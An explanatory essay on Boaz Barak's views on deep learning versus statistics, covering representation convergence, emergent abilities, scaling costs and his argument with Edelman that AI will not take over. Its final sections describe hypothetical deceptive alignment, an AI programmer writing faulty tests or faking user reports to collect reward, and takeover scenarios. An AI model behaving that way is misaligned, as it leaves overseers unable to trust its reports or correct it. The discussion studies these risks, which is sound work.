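Smith and colleagues think these joins work because the inputs already form well-separated clusters. The earliest joins failed, so stitching does not always work. But stitching a digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, which makes the improvement from the 25,000-image network harder to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* accepts the criticism and attributes the problem to differences in what networks ignore, which ordinary stitching does not detect. The 2021 results still show that differently trained networks are compatible, but compatibility is a weaker property than the similarity Barak inferred from it.

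### Do representations converge?

Researchers can also compare representations without joining the networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. To score how similar two representations are, they find each item's k nearest neighbors in both and compute the share that appears in both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations that were more alike.

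Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbors out of ten. With 1,024 pairs, chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbors, so the agreement is above chance but small. They leave open whether it counts as strong.

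Their explanation of convergence also helps the statistician's side of the argument. In contrastive learning, a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under idealized conditions, the best representation f satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ) + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If each occurs 10% of the time and both occur together 2% of the time, the ratio is 0.02/0.01 = 2 and its logarithm is about 0.69. For unrelated observations the logarithm is 0. So this kind of self-supervised training does estimate a definite statistical quantity, even though it uses no labels. If pictures and text recorded the same events without losing any information, both would lead to the same target. Real captions leave a lot out, and Huh and his co-authors found that more detailed captions improved agreement.

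Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even for unrelated representations. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both effects, the researchers shuffled which picture went with which caption and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation with language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear centered kernel alignment, a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbor score. They concluded that networks' representations are converging on which items are neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

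*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond local structure. The researchers linked all the items in each representation into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, and more capable models shared more of the links. Agreement weakened when they also required the links to have similar lengths.

Agreement between vision and language models is more fragile. When *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 items to millions, agreement on a small, fixed number of nearest neighbors fell between vision and language models but stayed stable between models of the same kind. The tendency of stronger language models to agree more with vision models also weakened among recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that this trend continues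 when the captions are informative enough, but agreement remains far below the level between two vision models or two language models. Barak's evidence comes from comparing image networks with each other, where the case for similar representations is much stronger.

### Why some examples are harder

Barak also argues that examples have an inherent difficulty, as exercises do for students. He cites "accuracy on the line", a pattern that Recht, Miller and their co-authors documented. They measured the accuracy of many classifiers on a standard test set and on a related one, such as CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points for the classifiers fell close to a line.

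*The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* explains this by giving each classifier a skill level and each example a difficulty level. The chance of a correct answer rises with skill and falls with difficulty. If one number really captures a classifier's skill, a classifier that beats another on one test set should also beat it on the other, so all the points should fall on a single rising curve. (A straight line requires further assumptions.)

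For each example, Kaplun, Ghosh and their co-authors, including Barak, tracked how a classifier's predicted probabilities changed as its overall accuracy improved during training. They called the result a difficulty profile and used the profiles to sort the examples in a dataset into types. The proportions of each type were similar for different architectures.

However, a single skill level can't describe every classifier. In the colored-digit experiment, the shape network and the color network both scored above 98% when color and shape agreed. If the colors were random, the shape network would still do well, but the color network would be right only about one time in ten. This is an example of Goodhart's law, though the researchers built it on purpose.

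Even where the pattern holds, it provides little support for the student picture, given what Barak concedes about mixed data. If a tenth of the photographs in a dataset are blurred, almost any method will do worse on them. Barak also notes that the pattern is not specific to self-supervised learning.

### Sudden abilities

Barak cites PaLM, a large language model from Google, to support the claim that deep networks gain new abilities. Its scores on some benchmarks jumped as the model grew, and it showed surprising abilities such as explaining jokes. He warns that the plots include only three model sizes, too few to tell a jump from a steep but smooth rise.

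Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from how researchers score the answers. For example, when models add two four-digit numbers, the share of perfect answers can rise sharply as the models get larger, even though the number of wrong characters in the same outputs falls gradually.

The effect follows from multiplying probabilities. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, all of which must succeed. If each step is 90% reliable, the whole task succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. For a task with 100 steps, almost the same rise happens when per-step reliability goes from 99% to 99.9%, so longer tasks become possible later, once each step is more reliable.

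A model with classical diminishing returns could therefore also appear to gain a new ability. If halving the error takes four times the data, reducing the error per step from 40% to 5% takes 64 times the data and raises success on the ten-step task from 0.6% to 60%. Here finer distinctions produce a new ability, although Barak had contrasted the two.

Barak responded to the mirage argument in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 post on Windows on Theory. He compared the jumps in ability to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. He accepted that a different score can make a sharp curve smooth, but denied that all emergent abilities are a mirage. Many real tasks, especially ones that require reasoning, fail if a single step fails, and people often don't know how to break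 a task into steps before they have solved it. So even a precise forecast of a model's loss may not reveal which new tasks the model will solve. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei also finds the mirage argument unconvincing, and stresses that emergence is not easily predicted from the results of smaller models.

This defense is a weaker claim than the original comparison with students. On this account, the sudden change comes from the task, and the explanation applies to any learner that gets better at the individual steps.

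### Hidden progress on parities

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak and five co-authors found a different kind of sudden change. They trained networks on sparse parities. Each input is a string of n random bits, and its label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden set of k positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets.

Very little data is enough to identify the right set. A wrong set matches the label of a random example half the time, so it matches 21 examples in a row with probability 1/2²¹. The chance that any wrong set matches all 21 is below 1%. Finding the right set is harder, because knowing only some of its bits does not help predict the label. Someone who knows two of the three bits still guesses correctly only half the time. Theodosis used this property to explain why parities are hard for gradient descent. When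 the hidden set can be any subset of the bits, the number of steps gradient descent needs grows exponentially with input length.

Networks can nevertheless learn sparse parities when k is small. In the talk slides *Studies in feature learning through the lens of sparse Boolean functions*, co-author Ben Edelman lists several architectures that learned the n = 50, k = 3 case, including a small transformer and a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. Their performance stayed at chance for a long time and then improved abruptly.

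Edelman gives several reasons to doubt that the random element in training searches blindly until it finds the right bits. A blind search would sometimes succeed early by chance, but the networks never succeeded much earlier than usual. The course of training also depended more on the starting weights than on the later randomness. The mathematics supports gradual learning instead. For suitable starting weights, the average gradient is slightly different for the relevant bits from the first step, and training can accumulate this difference. The researchers found quantities inside the network that improved continuously and predicted when it would succeed.

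Changing the score would not remove this jump, because the loss, a smooth measure, also drops abruptly. The gradual progress is visible only in the weights. Parities are therefore better evidence than the PaLM curves for Barak's comparison with a student for whom a concept suddenly "clicks". Learning parities also depends on learning features, since a linear classifier on fixed features would need a number of features that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k.

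However, parities are an artificial task. The jump also happens during the training of a single network, whereas the jumps in PaLM appeared between models of different sizes. Edelman says it is still an open question why abilities emerge as networks grow.

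## Reception and Barak's later writing on AI

*The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* has drawn few documented responses. The post has four comments on Windows on Theory, and Barak thanks Lucas Janson and Preetum Nakkiran for reading early versions. The essay's later influence is clearest in Barak's own work.

On 30 October 2023 Barak gave an online talk at the University of California San Diego under nearly the same title, *The Uneasy Relation Between Deep Learning and Statistics* (2023). The abstract gives three reasons why statistical tools should not work for deep learning: the optimization problem is not convex, models are often large enough to overfit, and the task a network trains on can differ radically from the task people use it for. The abstract puts more weight on model size relative to data than the essay did. Barak also compares networks with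 people more cautiously, calling the resemblance an "emerging intuition" and limiting it to some aspects of learning.

### Curriculum learning and the limits of the metaphor

In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), Barak still stands by the claim that human learning is a better metaphor for deep learning than statistical learning, but he gives an example where the metaphor misleads. Students learn best when exercises progress from easy to hard, as on the commercial math platforms mentioned in the earlier essay. If training a network is like teaching a student, ordering the training examples by difficulty, known as curriculum learning, should help a lot. Barak had not yet seen a convincing demonstration that it does.

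This counts against the student picture more than Barak's brief mention suggests, because the student and statistical pictures lead to different predictions here. Someone fitting a statistical model minimizes an average over the whole dataset, which doesn't depend on the order of the data. Barak adds that filtering the data for higher quality does seem to help, but a statistician would expect that too.

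In the same post, he defends the idea that a network's abilities go beyond what its loss measures. Critics had called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch together word sequences from their training data without reference to meaning. Barak accepts that training rewards a kind of parroting, but supports his view by comparing two sizes of GPT-3. The loss was 1.97 for the model with 13 billion parameters and 1.73 for the one with 175 billion, so the larger model gave the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a typical probability of 17.7%, compared with 14% for the smaller one. Accuracy on three-digit subtraction rose from 9.2% to 94.2%.

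Compounding errors explain part of that jump. If an answer has three digits and errors in the digits are independent, accuracy per digit rose from about 45% to 98%, which is still a far bigger change than you would expect from the loss. The loss averages over all kinds of text, and subtraction problems make up very little of that text, so a large gain on them barely changes the average. A statistician could accept this explanation and still hold that training fits a model.

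Barak accepts the comparison with humans when it concerns how skills form, but rejects the assumption that a system with human skills will also have human motives or a human mix of abilities. He objects to describing AI systems as a new species, partly because intelligence and agency evolved together in humans but need not go together in machines. He also expects a long period in which AI systems are better than people at some skills and worse at others.

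### What scaling would cost

The other two posts discussed here do not mention the essay, so their connection to it is an inference. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, published one week after the essay, Barak asks how much larger the language models of 2022 would have to be to do many remote jobs as well as an above-average employee, which is one of several meanings of "artificial general intelligence". He assumes, optimistically, that size alone would be enough.

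His answer is at least 10 to 100 times larger, which he calls an extremely rough estimate. He bases it partly on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, because solving all of them seemed to require at least ten times PaLM's half-trillion parameters. He also cites an estimate that the human brain is equivalent to 100 trillion parameters, though he sees no reason why a network and a brain should have the same ability per parameter. Reliability is another obstacle, since a model that is right 95% of the time at each step will get through a 20-step conversation without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

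Training cost grows with the square of model size because two things grow at once:

1. Running a transformer once takes roughly one arithmetic operation per parameter, so a model with N parameters costs an amount proportional to N for each token it processes.
2. A larger model is only worth building if it also trains on more data. The Chinchilla study found that the number of training tokens should double whenever the number of parameters doubles, so the number of tokens is also proportional to N.

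The total cost is therefore proportional to N × N, so a model 100 times larger costs 10,000 times as much to train. Barak started from a training cost of $5 million for GPT-3, whose size he rounded to 100 billion parameters. A model with 10 trillion parameters would then cost $50 billion, and one with 100 trillion would cost $5 trillion. He thought nobody might ever build a system that cost more than $100 billion to train. Using the 10-trillion-parameter model to replace a worker would cost between $100 and $1,000 an hour, since it would have to generate its reasoning as well as its answers and choose the best of many attempts.

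These figures are based on 2022 hardware and prices. Barak concluded that generally useful AI was likely achievable but would require more than scale, including ways to train a model at a cost closer to N than to N².

The estimate fits the essay's claim that absolute size makes deep networks special, and Barak again cites the deep bootstrap experiments, this time to support training large models on more data. It fits less well with the essay's claim about sudden new abilities. He notes that performance often rises with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and suggests that a year after building a virtual sixth-grader, engineers should expect a virtual seventh-grader, not an Einstein. On one group of BIG-bench tasks, a simple extrapolation gave about four points for every tenfold increase in size. Under the square rule, training would cost 100 times as much for each further four points.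 A week earlier, he had listed diminishing returns of this kind as a mark of statistical fitting. He allows that PaLM's faster improvement might point to something better.

### Short training objectives and long-term goals

In November 2022 Barak and Ben Edelman, his co-author on the parity experiments, published *AI will change the world, but won't take it over…* They discuss the "loss of control" scenario, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and end up destroying much or all of humanity. They accept that future systems will far outperform people in many fields, but argue that the scenario also requires that only systems with long-term goals will be powerful in several key domains. Otherwise people could defend themselves with equally capable systems that have short-term goals.

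Barak and Edelman say that a system has a goal if pursuing it is the simplest explanation of the system's past actions. A goal is long-term if it requires planning on the scale of a world takeover. Winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing a program to a specification are short-term by this definition. One reader objected that science also depends on long-term plans. Richard Hamilton had outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, and in the meantime it was not obvious that the outline would be useful.

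Much of their case is about the unpredictability of business and politics, but part of it depends on how engineers train AI systems. They expect powerful systems to have short-term training objectives because long-term ones provide too little feedback to learn from. If each step has a 2% chance of leading to a dead end, a system rewarded only at the end will succeed about 13% of the time over 100 steps, but only about once in 24,000 attempts over 500. Predicting the next token avoids this problem because every token gives immediate feedback.

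A system trained this way could still spend months on a job after release and learn from it. Barak and Edelman reply that most of its abilities would already be fixed. A worker takes in about two million tokens a year, while a future model might train on a trillion. (They equate this with five million years of work, but the correct figure is 500,000.)

Their Claim 6 is that a long-term goal will consistently emerge from short-term training only if it is correlated with or causally related to the training objective. They argue that one can treat an AI system as a maximizer of whatever objective its training used. They illustrate this with a language model that repeats the word "blah" forever. Suppose ordinary text has a loss of 2 per token, so that 100 tokens have a total loss of 200. If the first ten repetitions have a loss of 8 each and the next ninety have a loss of 0.1 each, the total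 for the repetitive text is only 89. A model that planned ahead to minimize its total loss on its own output would therefore repeat itself. GPT-3 does not, because it was trained to predict the next token of text written by people.

They make the same point about an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its future work. It could write a faulty test, accepting a low reward now to collect high rewards later. They think this worry is unfounded if the AI was rewarded for each task separately during training.

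Barak and Edelman also suggest that engineers could extract powerful short-term modules from a system with long-term goals. They cite research that finds useful representations inside networks, and Stockfish, a chess program that borrowed ideas from the self-taught AlphaZero and later surpassed systems of that kind. This suggestion is the closest connection to the student picture. If useful skills are in a representation that many training methods produce, engineers might be able to keep the representation and discard whatever uses it to pursue a goal. Barak and Edelman also cite evidence that similar representations emerge regardless of the choices engineers make in training.

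However, extracting a planner is much harder than extracting a representation. A linear probe can reuse features for a new classification task, but nobody has shown that a similar method can separate the ability to plan from the goal the plans serve. In the comments on LessWrong, a forum where the post also appeared, Edelman agreed that such extraction would more likely than not be extremely hard. Barak called it an open question, and thought the more pressing problem might be preventing systems with short-term training from accidentally developing long-term goals.

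### Does the training objective matter?

Claim 6 is in tension with the 2022 essay, in which Barak held that a network's skills depend little on the exact loss. He speculated there that much of training consists of learning representations, "regardless of the objective that the model ostensibly optimizes". In Claim 6, he treats the objective as the main guide to what a system will try to do.

The two views are compatible if they concern different parts of a system. The same image representation can support one probe that sorts dogs from cats and another that sorts indoor scenes from outdoor ones, with the objective determining how each probe uses the representation. One could then infer little from the loss about which skills a network has, but a good deal about how it uses them. Barak does not say this explicitly, but his two-stage classifier suggests it.

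It works only for inputs that resemble the training data. In the colored-digit experiment, for example, low loss on images where shape and color agreed could not show which one a network relied on. Similarly, two systems could behave identically in training and pursue different goals afterwards.

The "blah" example is weak support for Claim 6 for a similar reason. It shows that GPT-3 does not plan ahead to lower its total loss. But a system can predict text well because training shaped it to do so, without trying to maximize anything, even in the short term. The essay's description of a network that has acquired a skill seems to fit this example at least as well as "maximizer" does.

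By June 2023 Barak had moved further from the idea of AI as a maximizer. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* he doubts that highly intelligent systems will pursue any single goal fanatically. He tends to agree with AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" hypothesis that greater intelligence usually brings less coherence, with several goals competing at once. This gives him another reason to doubt the takeover scenario, but it also undercuts the argument for Claim 6, because incoherent systems would not reliably maximize their training objective either.

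### The deceptive alignment objection

The most detailed objection in the LessWrong discussion concerned deceptive alignment, the possibility that a system behaves well in training because this serves some other goal. Suppose a system acquires an arbitrary long-term goal during training and is capable enough to recognize that it is in training. If its loss is high, gradient descent will change its weights and may remove the goal, so the best way to preserve the goal is to achieve a low loss. Almost any long-term goal would lead to this behavior, but very few short-term goals would, the obvious one being to minimize the loss itself. Training could then push a system toward either kind of goal, and it would be hard to tell which by testing the system's behavior.

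The objection is consistent with Claim 6 as worded, because the long-term goal causes the low loss, and this is the causal relation that Barak and Edelman ask for. But almost any goal could have that relation to almost any objective, so the requirement no longer rules out much. The commenter still considered the scenario speculative, and estimated a chance of about 25% that it would soon become a serious problem that resists simple fixes.

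Edelman replied that the story was "speculative but a priori plausible" and that current predictions about such tendencies were probably very inaccurate. He also gave reasons to doubt it. Gradient descent can improve a system with a suitable short-term goal over many training episodes, whereas a system with an unrelated long-term goal has to work out within each episode how to achieve a low loss, which should usually give worse results. If the goal is stored in a separate part of the system, engineers might also be able to penalize long-term goals directly. And deceptive alignment would have to happen in every powerful system to leave people without trustworthy ones.

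The last reply is less reassuring than it sounds because, as the commenter answered, people may be unable to tell which systems are trustworthy, and if they keep the ones that perform best, they may select deceptive ones.

The same commenter described a more ordinary way for short-term training to produce long-term goals. Suppose a company rewards an AI programmer for good user reports in the first hour after release, and the system learns to fake the reports. Months later the company discovers this and trains the system not to do it. The system may learn to be honest, or only to avoid the kinds of tampering that people eventually catch. In the second case, training has unintentionally extended the system's horizon from an hour to months. Barak answered that companies would give separate systems separate, measurable goals, such as writing code or finding bugs. That makes tampering harder,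 but each system still has an incentive to mislead whoever scores it.

### Reinforcement learning on longer tasks

Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. That is no longer true, as developers now use it to train language models on programming and mathematics. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

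Their argument about vanishing feedback helps explain how this became possible. The chance of reaching a reward depends on the number of steps and the chance of error at each one. With a 2% chance of a dead end at each step, a system almost never completes 500 steps, but with a 0.1% chance it does so about 61% of the time. A model that has already learned a great deal from predicting text can start with an error rate low enough for rewards on long tasks to be useful. The chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of steps, but this becomes an obstacle only on much longer tasks.

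In the LessWrong discussion, one of the two authors forecast that an AI system working alone for long periods would make progress in short steps that people could understand. A self-driving car, for example, would cross the United States by solving many small driving problems, and nobody would train it by rewarding it only if it reached Los Angeles. The forecast fits these agents fairly well, since they usually break their work into short steps and most of their training data is still text that they learn to predict. But developers also reward them for the final result of a long task, which is closer to the method the author expected nobody to use.

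A day of programming is still short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition, so the success of these agents does not show that only systems with long-term goals can be powerful. But it does make their example of the AI programmer less reassuring, because that example assumed that training rewards each task separately. When one reward covers a long job in which the agent writes both the code and the tests, the training objective favors accepting a loss at one step for a larger gain later.
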